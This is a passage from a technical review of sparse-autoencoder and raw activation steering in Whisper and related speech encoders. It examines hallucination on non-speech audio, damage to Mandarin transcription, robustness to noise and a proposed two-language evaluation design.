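| Large-v3 | None | 86.9 | 2.11 | 4.02 | 5.75 |
| | Raw, layer 32 | 82.4 | 4.11 | 6.73 | 7.09 |
| | SAE, layer 26 | 55.5 | 2.27 | 4.21 | 6.05 |
| | SAE, layer 32 | 29.0 | 2.38 | 4.87 | 6.55 |
| | SAE, layers 26 and 32 | 27.3 | 3.70 | 7.58 | 8.73 |

The headline figures in the abstract come from SAE steering at layer 12 in Whisper-small (14.1%) and at layers 26 and 32 in large-v3 (27.3%). The abstract reports "small WER degradation", which for Whisper-small meant 10–29% more errors, depending on the test set. The paper also says that SAE steering consistently improved English WER for Whisper-small, but WER rose on all three test sets at layer 12 and fell on two of them at layer 11. Steering made Chinese transcription much worse, as the next section describes.

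The abstract's figure for large-v3 is not the best result. Steering both layers instead of only layer 32 lowered the hallucination rate by another 1.7 points, but raised WER on clean audiobooks from 2.38% to 3.70%. The gain came entirely from UrbanSound8K, a collection of street noises. On the other two collections, WHAM! and FSD50K, steering layer 32 alone gave fewer hallucinations. The single-layer setting is therefore the better choice for usable English transcripts.

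The layer 1 result has the lowest hallucination rate in the table, 0.9%, but its word error rate is above 100%. This shows what can happen when someone optimises only the hallucination rate. One possible reason for the low rate is that a badly disturbed model has low confidence in everything it writes. Low confidence is one of the two conditions for Whisper to discard a segment, so damage alone can help lower the hallucination rate.

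Steering also failed in most of the other layers. Averaged over all 12 layers of Whisper-small, SAE steering gave a WER of 86.45% on clean audiobooks. Layers 11 and 12 were both under 5%, so layers 2 to 10 must have averaged about 100%. Their hallucination rates averaged about 44%. A strength tuned for the last layer is unsafe in most of the others, where gentler steering might work better.

Neither study reports a control with random features, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the choice of features. To run one, an evaluator would shift 25 other features in random directions, scale the total shift to the same length, and measure both rates again. If the hallucination rate fell almost as far, the selected features would have little to do with hallucination in particular.

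While tuning, Aparin and colleagues monitored WER on the same speech sets they later reported results on. This probably biased the English results only slightly, because they had only two settings to choose and more than 6,000 English utterances. Using LibriSpeech's separate development sets would have avoided the problem.

### Comparing the methods at the same word error rate

At layer 12 of Whisper-small, the hallucination rate was 14.1% with SAE steering and 65.6% with raw steering. But SAE steering also raised the WER on clean audiobooks by almost a point, while raw steering hardly changed it. SAE steering may have reduced hallucinations more only because it was stronger. An evaluator can separate the quality of the direction from the strength of the steering by comparing settings that raise WER on real speech by similar amounts.

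Two rows of the table, SAE steering at layer 11 and raw steering at layers 9 and 12, have similar WERs. Both are near 4.1% on clean audiobooks, and they differ by at most 0.21 points on the other two English sets.

| Non-speech test clips | SAE, layer 11 (%) | Raw, layers 9 and 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| WHAM! | 22.1 | 29.8 |
| FSD50K | 38.8 | 56.8 |
| All | 38.1 | 46.9 |

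The gap shrinks from 51 points to about 9, and raw steering is slightly ahead on UrbanSound8K. This is the closest match in the table, but it still compares different layers, with two interventions on one side and one on the other.

The SAE's lead is larger at settings that raise WER more. Its layer 12 setting left 14.1% hallucinations, compared with 40.6% for raw steering at layers 6, 9 and 12. At these settings, the SAE had a lower WER on clean audiobooks but a higher one on the other two sets, so neither method was better on WER overall. For large-v3, the single raw setting at layer 32 left more hallucinations than the SAE and had a higher WER on all three English sets. SAE steering therefore has a real advantage in this study, but for Whisper-small it is much smaller than the 51 points.

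Plotting a side-effect curve for each method on the same axes would show how large the advantage is. Aparin and colleagues plotted each method's hallucination rate and WER against strength while tuning, but on separate plots, and their final comparison uses only one strength per method. A third curve should show the effect of adding the SAE's constant vector to the original activations. If it matched ordinary SAE steering, an evaluator could use the SAE to find the direction, then run Whisper without the SAE and avoid the damage from reinsertion.

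### Silencing attention heads in the decoder

Another way to reduce hallucinations is to change the decoder. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the self-attention heads in large-v3's decoder that contribute most to invented text. Each decoder layer has 20 of these heads, which combine information from the tokens written so far. They disabled one head number at a time across all layers and counted how often Whisper still wrote anything for UrbanSound8K clips.

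Disabling heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered the rate from 99.97% to 24.10%. Also disabling head 0 raised the rate slightly and increased WER on clean audiobooks to 15.87%. Wang and colleagues then restored all the heads and retrained only heads 1, 6 and 11 on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, the rate was 15.51%, with almost no change in WER. When they retrained the whole decoder in the same way, the rate fell to 0.01% and WER rose to 100%, presumably because the model had learned to write nothing.

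The hallucination study compares its results for large-v3 with these:

| Method | Hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K (%) | How the study counts hallucinations | LibriSpeech clean WER (%) | LibriSpeech other WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm-Whisper, three heads disabled | 24.10 | Any text | 3.57 | 5.98 |
| Calm-Whisper, three heads retrained | 15.51 | Any text | 2.19 | 4.13 |
| SAE steering, layer 32 | 30.68 | Accepted by the filters | 2.38 | 4.87 |
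| SAE steering, layers 26 and 32 | 19.88 | Accepted by the filters | 3.70 | 7.58 |

The WER columns are comparable, since the two studies report nearly the same error for the intact model, but the hallucination rates are not. If steered Whisper writes a sentence that the filters reject, the clip counts as a success for SAE steering, whereas any text counts as a failure for Calm-Whisper. The filter rule can also overcount hallucinations, because a model that writes nothing may have a high average log-probability, and the rule would then count its empty transcript as a hallucination. Scoring all four models by both rules would allow a fair comparison.

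Even then, testing on UrbanSound8K would favour Calm-Whisper, because Wang and colleagues used that dataset both to choose which heads to retrain and to report their results, while Aparin and colleagues kept it out of their non-speech training and tuning data. Retraining three heads did the least damage to English, but it changes the model's weights permanently, whereas steering can be switched off for any recording.

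Aparin and colleagues interpret the success of encoder steering as a sign that hallucination isn't only a decoder problem. That is plausible, but an intervention in the encoder could also work by compensating for a fault later in the model. In *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025), linear probes on large-v3's decoder separated speech from non-speech perfectly in layers 10 to 28, even though Whisper had transcribed most of the non-speech clips as words. The speech and non-speech clips came from different collections, and the probes read the decoder's state after Whisper had finished generating the transcript, so differences in recording quality or in the text itself may have helped. If the result holds, the decoder generates text for non-speech despite having the information to distinguish it from speech.

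It also suggests a simple baseline to compare steering against. A probe could flag suspicious transcripts without changing the encoder, so it would never introduce a wrong word into a transcript it accepted. The downside would be the share of real speech it rejected by mistake.

### What each hallucination rate counts

Published rates for Whisper differ so much that they can seem to describe different models. This table collects rates for models without steering:

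| Model | Clips | What counts as a hallucination | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | FSD50K without speech labels | No-speech probability below 0.5 | 27 |
| Small | FSD50K test set | Accepted by the two filters | 81.9 |
| Small | FSD50K test set, filtered by label | Accepted by the two filters | 80.8 |
| Large-v3 | FSD50K test set | Accepted by the two filters | 75.0 |
| Large-v3 | 1,168 voice-free FSD50K clips | Transcript contains words | 89.9 |
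| Large-v3 | Same 1,168 clips | Transcript contains anything | 100 |
| Large-v3 | UrbanSound8K | Accepted by the two filters | 95.98 |
| Large-v3 | UrbanSound8K | Transcript contains anything | 99.97 |

The choice of clips is an unlikely explanation for the gap between 27% and 82% in Whisper-small. AudioSAE left out FSD50K clips with speech labels, but when Aparin and colleagues removed clips labelled as speech, music or human sounds in the later study, the rate fell only from 81.9% to 80.8%. (The paper says that 3,463 clips remained after this step, but its own counts show that 3,463 is the number removed from the training and test sets together.)

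The rules can explain the difference. Every clip with a no-speech probability below 0.5 counts under both. If the two sets of clips are similar, another 54% or so count only under the later rule, either because the probability was between 0.5 and 0.6 or because Whisper was confident in its text. AudioSAE's steered rate of about 12% therefore doesn't mean that Whisper would have discarded the other 88% of clips, since an unknown share of them may still have passed the second filter.

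Both rules measure the filters' decision, which a steering method can change without changing the text. If steering raised the no-speech probability and lowered the model's confidence, the hallucination rate would fall even if the decoder still wrote "thank you for watching". OpenAI's own software would then discard the sentence, so the user would benefit. But Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a widely used program for running models in production, doesn't offer these filters. A vLLM user would still see the sentence.

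Counting any output as a hallucination treats a stray full stop the same as an invented sentence. Wang and colleagues found that large-v3 transcribed 55.2% of the UrbanSound8K clips as the single word "so", while only 8.5% of the hallucinations were longer than five tokens. Retraining the three heads reduced these longer ones from 742 to 91. An evaluator could report both the total and the number of longer hallucinations, since a fabricated sentence is more likely to mislead a reader than a stray "so".

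The tests also use separate recordings for speech and non-speech, but real recordings often contain both. In Koenecke and colleagues' data, invented text most affected people whose speech had long pauses. Neither steering study tests whether Whisper outputs no text during a pause and then transcribes the next sentence correctly. A test could join LibriSpeech utterances with a few seconds of room noise between them, so that the correct text and the location of each gap are known.

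### Checking that Whisper still writes phrases people really say

The easiest way to stop Whisper from inventing "thank you for watching" is to make it less likely to write the phrase at all, even when somebody says it. WER on LibriSpeech may not reveal this problem, because its audiobooks contain few such phrases.

Zolkepli built a test for this from 40,891 phrases, in 100 languages, that Whisper is known to invent. A text-to-speech system spoke the more common phrases, and the test measures how often a model recovers the phrase from 6,267 of these clips. Among five versions of Whisper, a Malay fine-tune invented speech least often, producing text for 9.3% of the voice-free FSD50K clips compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3, and produced no text for 58% of clips containing repeated speech.

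The paper then fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 configurations, each with and without spoken phrases in the training data. One pair shows how badly WER can mislead. The last column covers 4,421 real recordings in which a speech detector found no voice:

| Model | LibriSpeech clean WER (%) | Spoken phrases recovered (%) | Voice-free clips with invented words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-v3 | 3.5 | 69.8 | 99.9 |
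| Fine-tuned without spoken phrases | 4.1 | 51.1 | 15.0 |
| Fine-tuned with spoken phrases | 4.1 | 82.7 | 47.8 |

The original model's rate is near 100% partly because Zolkepli collected clips on which large-v3 had written words. The version trained without spoken phrases looks clearly better on WER and invented words alone, but it misses about half of the phrases when someone really says them, while the version trained with them recovers more than the original model. Adding the spoken phrases also reduced invented words in 31 of the 33 pairs, but this pair is one of the exceptions.

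These models are fine-tuned, so the numbers don't measure what SAE steering would do. The same test would work unchanged on a steered Whisper, and it evaluates transcripts rather than filters. Synthetic voices may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones, but steered and unsteered Whisper would transcribe the same clips.

### Steering toward a different accent

Encoder steering has uses beyond reducing hallucinations. *SALSA* (2026) notes that steering in language models that accept speech usually changes the encoder's output before it reaches the language model. In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used raw activations, without an SAE, and scored the transcripts directly. They worked on Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder has 32 layers of the same kind as Whisper's.

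For each of eight accents, they averaged the activations separately for accented and standard English recordings of the same sentences, then added the difference between the two averages to every frame of new recordings. The new recordings shared no speakers or sentences with those used to compute the difference. For Scottish speakers, WER fell from 26.72% to 6.80%, compared with 9.25% after fine-tuning on 197 pairs of recordings.

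The size of that improvement depends partly on the test set. Sun and colleagues picked half of the utterances from those the model got wrong and half from those it got completely right. The first half had plenty of room to improve, and even a random disturbance would correct some of its errors. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how many, and an ordinary sample of Scottish speech would give a more realistic starting WER.

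Their layer results also bear on which layer to steer in Whisper. A measure of how far steering moved the vectors towards standard English was highest from layer 21 onward (counting from 0), but the transcripts improved most at layers 15 to 19. Steering the final layer greatly increased WER for every accent. Aparin and colleagues chose Whisper's last layer because their classifiers scored best there. That worked reasonably well for them in English, but a layer whose vectors score well isn't necessarily a good one to steer. The reliable way to choose is to tune the strength separately for each layer and compare the transcripts.

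## Transfer to other languages, noise and recordings

Most of the speech results so far come from English, much of it read aloud in quiet rooms. An SAE that does well there can fail on Mandarin or in a noisy café in several ways, and papers tend to describe all of them as a failure to "transfer". Suppose an SAE has a feature for the sound "s". Under new conditions, four separate things can go wrong:

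| Question | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the SAE still reconstruct? | Reinsert the reconstruction at one layer and compare the error rate with the intact model's on the same recordings | Mandarin transcripts get worse although nobody has steered anything |
| Does the feature still fire? | Keep the old threshold and count the "s" frames in which the feature is active | The feature is inactive on "s" in a noisy room |
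| Does it keep its meaning? | Count how often it fires on frames of other sounds | In Mandarin it also fires on "sh" |
| Does steering have the same effect? | Apply the same shift and draw a new side-effect curve | A shift that is harmless in English ruins Mandarin |

The SAE, the threshold and the steering vector must stay frozen. If the evaluator refits any of them on Mandarin, the result shows that the method works in Mandarin, but not that the English features transfer.

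An SAE may pass one test and fail another. For example, it could reconstruct Mandarin speech well while its features fire on sounds unrelated to the labels they were given using English speech.

### Chinese transcripts under reinsertion and steering

The only published cross-language figures for SAEs in Whisper come from the hallucination study. Aparin and colleagues measured the CER on two collections of Chinese speech, the Chinese part of FLEURS (945 recordings) and AISHELL-1 (141,600 recordings). The last column gives the WER on the English part of FLEURS for comparison.

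| Model | Setting | FLEURS Chinese CER (%) | AISHELL-1 CER (%) | FLEURS English WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Intact | 21.96 | 26.98 | 9.60 |
| | SAE inserted, no steering, average over layers | 30.43 | 36.04 | 8.81 |
| | SAE steering, layer 11 | 33.57 | 35.70 | 9.48 |
| | SAE steering, layer 12 | 79.01 | 92.98 | 12.38 |
| | Raw steering, layer 12 | 32.25 | 32.95 | 8.22 |
| Large-v3 | Intact | 9.29 | 10.54 | 5.75 |
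| | SAE inserted, no steering, average over layers | 19.09 | 21.05 | 11.55 |
| | SAE steering, layer 26 | 21.47 | 26.61 | 6.05 |
| | SAE steering, layer 32 | 42.87 | 39.27 | 6.55 |
| | Raw steering, layer 32 | 5.62 | 14.21 | 7.09 |

Steering layer 12 of Whisper-small raised English WER by only one to three points but made Chinese transcripts almost useless.

Aparin and colleagues suggest that the SAE distorts Chinese because its training data contained no Chinese speech. The results for Whisper-small fit this explanation, since reinsertion alone raised the Chinese CER by 8 to 9 points and slightly lowered the English WER on FLEURS. The results for large-v3 fit it less well, because reinsertion doubled the error rate on FLEURS in both languages, even though the SAEs had been trained on English.

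Raw steering, which doesn't use an SAE, is another problem for the explanation. At layer 12 of Whisper-small, it raised the Chinese CER by 10 points on FLEURS and 6 on AISHELL-1, while English results stayed the same or improved. Part of the harm therefore comes from steering the encoder away from hallucination, whether or not an SAE supplies the direction. Whisper-small already gets about a quarter of Chinese characters wrong, so a smaller disturbance may be enough to break the transcript.

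Testing a language that Whisper transcribes well but the SAE was not trained on, perhaps Spanish, could separate these explanations. If Whisper still transcribed Spanish well after the SAE's reconstructions were reinserted, missing training data would be a poor explanation for the damage to Chinese. Retraining the SAE with Mandarin speech added would be a more direct test but would take more compute.

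Two features of Whisper could also inflate the Chinese figures. Unless the user sets the language, Whisper predicts it from the audio before transcribing, and the study used the default decoding options. If steering caused Whisper to identify Mandarin as English, the transcript could be in English letters. Every Chinese character would then count as wrong and the extra letters as insertions, so the CER could be far above 100%. Whisper can also write Chinese in either simplified or traditional characters, and CER counts a correct character in the wrong script as an error. An evaluator can set the language by hand, convert all text to one script and see how much of the error remains.

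Counting deleted, substituted and inserted characters separately would help identify the cause of the errors. If most were deletions, that would mean steering makes Whisper treat Mandarin as non-speech. Mostly substitutions would point to misheard words, and many insertions would point to English spelling or runaway text. Steering layer 1 of Whisper-small gave a CER of 751% on FLEURS, so Whisper must have inserted at least six and a half characters for every character in the correct text. English spelling alone is unlikely to add that many, so runaway text is probably the main problem there.

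### Splitting the damage between reconstruction and steering

The rise in CER at a given layer $l$ is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{C_l^{\text{steered}} - C^{\text{intact}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\left(C_l^{\text{SAE}} - C^{\text{intact}}\right)}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\left(C_l^{\text{steered}} - C_l^{\text{SAE}}\right)}_{\text{steering}}$$

Here $C_l^{\text{SAE}}$ is the CER with the SAE inserted at layer $l$ and no steering. For layer 12 of Whisper-small on FLEURS, the total is 79.0 − 22.0, or 57 points. The split depends entirely on $C_{12}^{\text{SAE}}$, and the study reports the unsteered CER only as an average over all 12 layers. These are three possible values:

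| Unsteered CER at layer 12 (%) | Damage from reconstruction (points) | Damage from steering (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25.0 | 3.0 | 54.0 |
| 30.4 (the average) | 8.5 | 48.6 |
| 60.0 | 38.0 | 19.0 |

The average doesn't rule out any of these rows. If the other 11 layers left the CER at its intact value, layer 12 would have to be at 124% to bring the average up to 30.4%, so reconstruction could in principle account for all the damage. The real CER at layer 12 without steering is probably much lower, because layer 11 had a CER of 33.6% even with steering, and the SAE at the last layer barely affected English in AudioSAE. A single run with the unsteered SAE at layer 12 would measure it directly.

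The split matters because the two kinds of damage have different remedies. Adding the reconstruction error back after the shift would reduce the reconstruction damage, and training the SAE on more languages might also reduce it. If the steering direction itself harms Mandarin, neither would help, and the evaluator would need a smaller shift, other features or another layer.

Layer 11 looks like a better choice for a multilingual system. Its steered CER on AISHELL-1 is 35.7%, slightly below the unsteered average, so steering may have added almost no error there. The previous section compared this setting with raw steering at layers 9 and 12, which had a similar English WER but left more hallucinations. That raw setting also harmed Chinese transcription more, with a CER of 38.5% on FLEURS and 37.2% on AISHELL-1.

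One collection per language is not enough to tell whether steering helps in that language. In Mandarin, raw steering of large-v3 lowered the CER on FLEURS from 9.3% to 5.6% but raised it on AISHELL-1 from 10.5% to 14.2%.

### Phonological directions in raw activations

The evidence that meaning carries over between languages is much better for raw activations. Choi and colleagues scored the sound analogies described earlier, such as "d" minus "t" plus "p" for "b". An analogy succeeds if the combined vector is closer to "b" than a randomly chosen other sound is, but not as close as another "b" is. This test is fairly easy because the combined vector only has to be closer than the average wrong sound.

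They ran it on English and on VoxAngeles, a set of archive recordings from 95 other languages. About two-thirds of the VoxAngeles analogies include a sound absent from the English set. These are the shares that succeeded:

| Representation | English (%) | 95 other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large | 92 | 93 |
| HuBERT-large | 94 | 45 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 61 | 39 |
| MFCC, a compact description of the spectrum | 19 | 19 |
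| Spectrogram | 0 | 0 |

All three encoders were trained only on English speech, so the structure that WavLM keeps on new sounds can't come from training on those languages. HuBERT loses half of its successes, even though it does slightly better than WavLM on English.

HuBERT's worse results on foreign languages could be due to the languages or the recordings, because both changed. HuBERT was trained on audiobooks, while WavLM's training data included podcasts and artificially added noise, which could make it more tolerant of archive audio. The MFCC score is the same on both sets, so the archive recordings are not harder for every representation. Running the test on English recordings from a similar archive would separate the two causes. The results also cover only common sounds, because Choi and colleagues required at least 50 examples of each, which reduced 567 sounds to 57.

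A second experiment tested whether changing the vectors has the same effect in new languages. Choi and colleagues used some of the VoxAngeles languages to compute directions for eight properties. They added these directions to WavLM's vectors for single sounds in the remaining languages and turned the result back into audio. The acoustic measurements changed in the expected way, and changed more when the added vectors were larger. The experiment used only one vocoder (the program that generates the audio), which could have shaped some of the effects. SAE features in speech encoders still need to be tested this way.

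Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis*, measured the same kind of contrast in people with dysarthria, a group of speech disorders caused by neurological damage. They projected HuBERT-base's vectors for each sound onto a direction such as nasality, then computed how well the direction separates the two classes of sound:

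$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections for nasal sounds, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are those for non-nasal sounds. In one English dataset, $d'$ for nasality was 4.2 for a healthy speaker and 1.1 for a speaker with severe dysarthria. Across 890 speakers of five languages, $d'$ on the consonant contrasts tended to be lower in speakers with more severe dysarthria, with correlations of about −0.5.

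HuBERT was trained only on English, so this result is evidence that it can separate nasal from other sounds in Dutch or Mandarin. But Muller and colleagues computed a new direction from healthy speakers of each language, so they did not test whether the English direction works in other languages. An evaluation of SAE features could easily have the same limitation if it chooses the best "nasal" feature separately for each language. It would show that each language has such a feature, but the feature may differ between languages.

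The follow-up, *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (2026), covers 12 languages and six encoders. For each disease, it compares profiles of five consonant contrasts across languages and finds an average cosine similarity above 0.95. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because lists of positive numbers tend to have high cosines anyway. For example, the uneven profile (4, 3, 3, 2, 3) has a cosine of 0.98 with the flat profile (3, 3, 3, 3, 3). Subtracting each profile's mean first would give a stricter comparison.

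Muller and colleagues also warn that absolute $d'$ values are not comparable between languages. A $d'$ of 2 could be normal in one collection and low in another. The same may well be true of a feature's activations, so a drop from English to Mandarin is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same two collections.

### Features shared between languages

Researchers have already used SAEs to look for features that several languages share in text models. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found features that represent grammatical concepts across languages. It also tested how such features affect the model's output, and found that intervening on them could make the model predict plural verbs in different languages.

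*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for the opposite, features tied to a single language, by comparing activations between languages. A version for speech could be

$$\nu_j^{L} = \bar z_j^{L} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{L' \neq L} \bar z_j^{L'}$$

where $\bar z_j^{L}$ is the average activation of feature $j$ in language $L$, and $n$ is the number of languages. A value near zero means that the feature is about as active in $L$ as elsewhere.

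In speech, this score needs a correction for how common each sound is. Suppose a feature fires at 2.0 on every "s" and on no other sound. If "s" fills 6% of frames in one language and 2% in another, its average activations are 0.12 and 0.04, and a shared feature looks specific to the first language. Averaging only over frames of "s" removes the difference.

No published SAE study of a speech encoder appears to test whether a feature keeps its meaning from one language to another. *Listening at the Right Layer* combines sparse features with speech recognition in several languages that have little training data, but its language results concern which layer to use. Choosing a layer by the geometry of its vectors, which requires no labels, gave a lower CER in 11 of 12 combinations of language and encoder. This is a reason for SAE evaluations to test several layers in each language, because the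 best layer for English may not be the best for Mandarin.

### Features that stop firing in noise

The most relevant result on noise comes from Batra and colleagues' audit of seven audio encoders. When they corrupted the audio, the embeddings (output vectors) of Whisper-S kept nearly the same direction, but the sparse features that a classifier relied on stopped firing, and the classifier's score dropped more than in any other case. The abstract gives neither the noise levels nor the size of the drop, so it shows that this can happen but not how much noise it takes.

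Noise can switch a feature off even when the speech encoder's vectors for clean and noisy speech have a high cosine similarity. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$, so a similarity of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.2. Suppose a feature's encoder weights also have length 1, its score on clean speech is 0.25, and it fires above 0.15. Noise that moves the vector by 0.2 could lower the score to about 0.05, and the feature would no longer fire.

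The cosine can also be high because all the vectors share a large common part. If every clip's vector is a common part of length 10 plus a perpendicular part of length 1 unique to that clip, two clips whose unique parts are at right angles still have a cosine of 0.99. Subtracting the average vector before computing the cosine fixes this. The similarity between different clean clips is a useful reference point, since noise that moves a clip's vector as far as a neighbouring clip's vector is not negligible.

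Speech features may also disappear in noise because they compete with other features. A TopK SAE keeps 50 features per frame, however much is going on in the recording. If a passing lorry activates 20 strong features, 20 speech features are dropped, even if their scores have not changed. A fixed threshold would keep them. An evaluator can count the features dropped only because of the limit by running the same noisy audio under both rules.

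The features may still carry the information when the classifier's score drops in noise. To check, the evaluator can train a new classifier on features from noisy clips and test it on other noisy clips. If the new classifier recovers the score, different features carry the information in noise. The names given to the original features would then be unreliable for noisy speech, but the SAE would still be usable.

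The amount of noise in the SAE's training data also matters. AudioSAE added noise with a probability of 5% and music with a probability of 2.5%, at signal-to-noise ratios from 0 decibels, where speech and noise are equally strong, to 20 decibels. Apart from noise already present in the recordings, this training includes few noisy mixtures, and a test at −5 decibels would use louder noise relative to the speech than any AudioSAE added.

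### Hallucination classifiers on unfamiliar noise

The hallucination study tested its classifiers on noise collections they had not been trained on. Aparin and colleagues report the AUC averaged over layers:

| Training clips | Test clips | Small, raw | Small, SAE | Large-v3, raw | Large-v3, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSAN noise | MUSAN noise (cross-validation) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
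| MUSAN noise | FSD50K | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| MUSAN noise | UrbanSound8K | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| MUSAN noise | WHAM! | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| WHAM! | WHAM! | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| All three | WHAM! | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

For Whisper-small, a classifier trained on MUSAN to predict hallucinations does no better than guessing on WHAM!, with either representation. The SAE's training data included both collections, so unfamiliar noise can't explain the failure. The classifier has learned differences between MUSAN clips that don't predict which WHAM! clips make Whisper hallucinate.

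The small training set could also explain the failure. MUSAN supplies only 930 clips, compared with 20,000 from WHAM!. Whisper-small hallucinated on 79% of the MUSAN clips, which leaves about 190 non-hallucinated examples for training a classifier with 6,144 inputs. Training on 930 random WHAM! clips and testing on MUSAN and FSD50K would show how much of the failure comes from the small sample.

The SAE features do not consistently transfer better than raw activations. They have an advantage on UrbanSound8K with large-v3 but none on WHAM!. The different pooling rules described in the section on top-k probing also affect this comparison.

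Steering transferred much better than prediction. In AudioSAE, steering at strength 1 with 100 features chosen on FSD50K lowered false detections on WHAM! from 51% to 14%, with a WER of 5.5%. In the later study, steering the last layer of Whisper-small reduced hallucinations on UrbanSound8K from 67.1% to 8.7%. Neither the SAE nor the classifier was trained on UrbanSound8K.

The two results are compatible because a classifier has to distinguish between clips, whereas steering can succeed by pushing every clip towards "no speech". Good transfer of the steering effect is therefore weak evidence that the features detect the cause of hallucinations. A random shift of the same size might transfer just as well.

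### From audiobooks to podcasts

Guta and colleagues tested their routed SAE, which keeps separate groups of features for words and voice, on a different type of recording. They trained it on LibriSpeech audiobooks with the SPEAR encoder, froze it, and applied it to MSP-Podcast. Only the probes were new, trained on podcasts. The table compares it with an SAE trained on the podcasts themselves:

| Routes | Features used | SAE trained on | Phone error (%) | Speaker accuracy (%) |
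|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Linguistic | LibriSpeech | 43.92 | 12.82 |
| | | MSP-Podcast | 30.58 | 20.67 |
| | Paralinguistic | LibriSpeech | 99.72 | 82.71 |
| | | MSP-Podcast | 81.79 | 76.47 |
| Learned | Linguistic | LibriSpeech | 44.56 | 3.00 |
| | | MSP-Podcast | 35.01 | 32.29 |
| | Paralinguistic | LibriSpeech | 90.38 | 82.29 |
| | | MSP-Podcast | 89.15 | 73.83 |

After transfer, phones are still much easier to read from the linguistic route, and the speaker from the paralinguistic one. The transferred SAE separates speakers from words more completely than the one trained on podcasts. But its linguistic route lost a lot of phonetic information, with an error of 43.9%, compared with 30.6% in the fixed version.

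The phones may be missing because a dictionary trained on audiobooks captures less of what is in a podcast frame. This seems more likely than that they moved to the other route, where they are nearly unreadable. The transferred SAE's reconstruction error and the phone error of its full code on podcasts would help settle this, but the paper reports neither.

The comparison also changes several things at once. Podcasts differ from audiobooks in microphone, background noise, emotion and manner of speaking, and the SAE trained on them had extra training objectives for emotion. Playing LibriSpeech through a simulated telephone line or a reverberant room would change only the recording conditions. If the phone error stayed low, the manner of speaking would be a more likely cause than the recording conditions.

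### A test with two languages and three noise levels

The following design covers all four questions for Whisper-small in English and Mandarin. It uses FLEURS, which has translations of the same sentences in both languages, so the topics and reading style are similar.

**Recordings.** The evaluator makes three versions of every recording: clean, with noise at 10 decibels, and with noise at 0 decibels. UrbanSound8K is a suitable source of noise because it was not among the SAE's listed training collections. The evaluator uses the same noise clips and levels for both languages, which gives six conditions.

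A forced aligner marks the phonemes in the clean recordings. The noisy copies have the same timing, so they can reuse these labels and the aligner doesn't need to run on noisy audio. The evaluator then picks sounds that both languages have, such as "m", "n", "f", "s" and the vowels in *see* and *father*. Spelling is a poor guide to which sounds match, because the "b" in pinyin, Mandarin's Latin spelling, is an unvoiced sound closer to the "p" in *spin* than to an English "b". Mandarin vowels also carry tones, so it is worth checking whether a vowel feature fires on all of them.

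**Features and baseline.** The evaluator chooses the best SAE feature for each phoneme using clean English training recordings. The baseline is a direction in the raw activations, calculated as the average vector for that phoneme minus the average for all other sounds. Each feature and direction gets a threshold at which it fires on 1% of the clean English frames that don't contain its phoneme. The features, directions and thresholds then stay fixed for all six conditions.

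**Firing and meaning.** Two numbers describe each detector in each condition. The hit rate is the share of the phoneme's frames in which it fires, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other frames in which it fires. Here are made-up results for "s":

| Condition | SAE feature: hits (%) | SAE feature: false alarms (%) | Raw direction: hits (%) | Raw direction: false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
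| English, clean | 60 | 1.0 | 70 | 1.0 |
| English, 0 decibels | 20 | 0.5 | 55 | 3.0 |
| Mandarin, clean | 58 | 6.0 | 66 | 2.0 |

In noise, this SAE feature often fails to fire, but it still indicates "s" when it does. In Mandarin, it fires on "s" as often as before but also fires on many other sounds. These may be the two Mandarin consonants that resemble "sh". The raw direction degrades less in Mandarin, so the encoder still separates the sounds and the problem is in the SAE feature.

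Precision would be misleading here because it depends on how common the phoneme is. A feature with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a precision of 76% in a language where "s" fills 5% of frames, but 55% in one where it fills 2%. The feature would seem less specific to "s" in the second language, even though its hit and false-alarm rates are the same in both.

A second round should select features on Mandarin and test them on English. If the Mandarin features work on English but the English features don't work on Mandarin, the English features may be too narrow. If neither set works on the other language, the SAE probably has separate features for the two languages.

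**Reconstruction and steering.** The evaluator picks one layer and compares three methods, each at four strengths:

1. Ordinary SAE steering, which replaces the encoder's vector with the shifted reconstruction.
2. The SAE's steering vector added to the original activations.
3. Raw steering.

The intact model and the unsteered SAE bring the total to 14 settings, which means 84 passes through the test recordings across six conditions. The evaluator should score English by CER as well as WER, so that both languages have scores in the same unit. The evaluator sets the language by hand and converts all Chinese text to one script.

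Running each setting on the noise clips alone also gives a hallucination rate that doesn't depend on the language. The side-effect plot for each condition has this rate on one axis and the CER on the other, with one curve per method. The first curve starts at the CER with the unsteered SAE, and the second and third start at the intact model's CER. The gap between these starting points is the damage from reconstruction in that language at that noise level. Any further rise in CER along a curve comes from steering.

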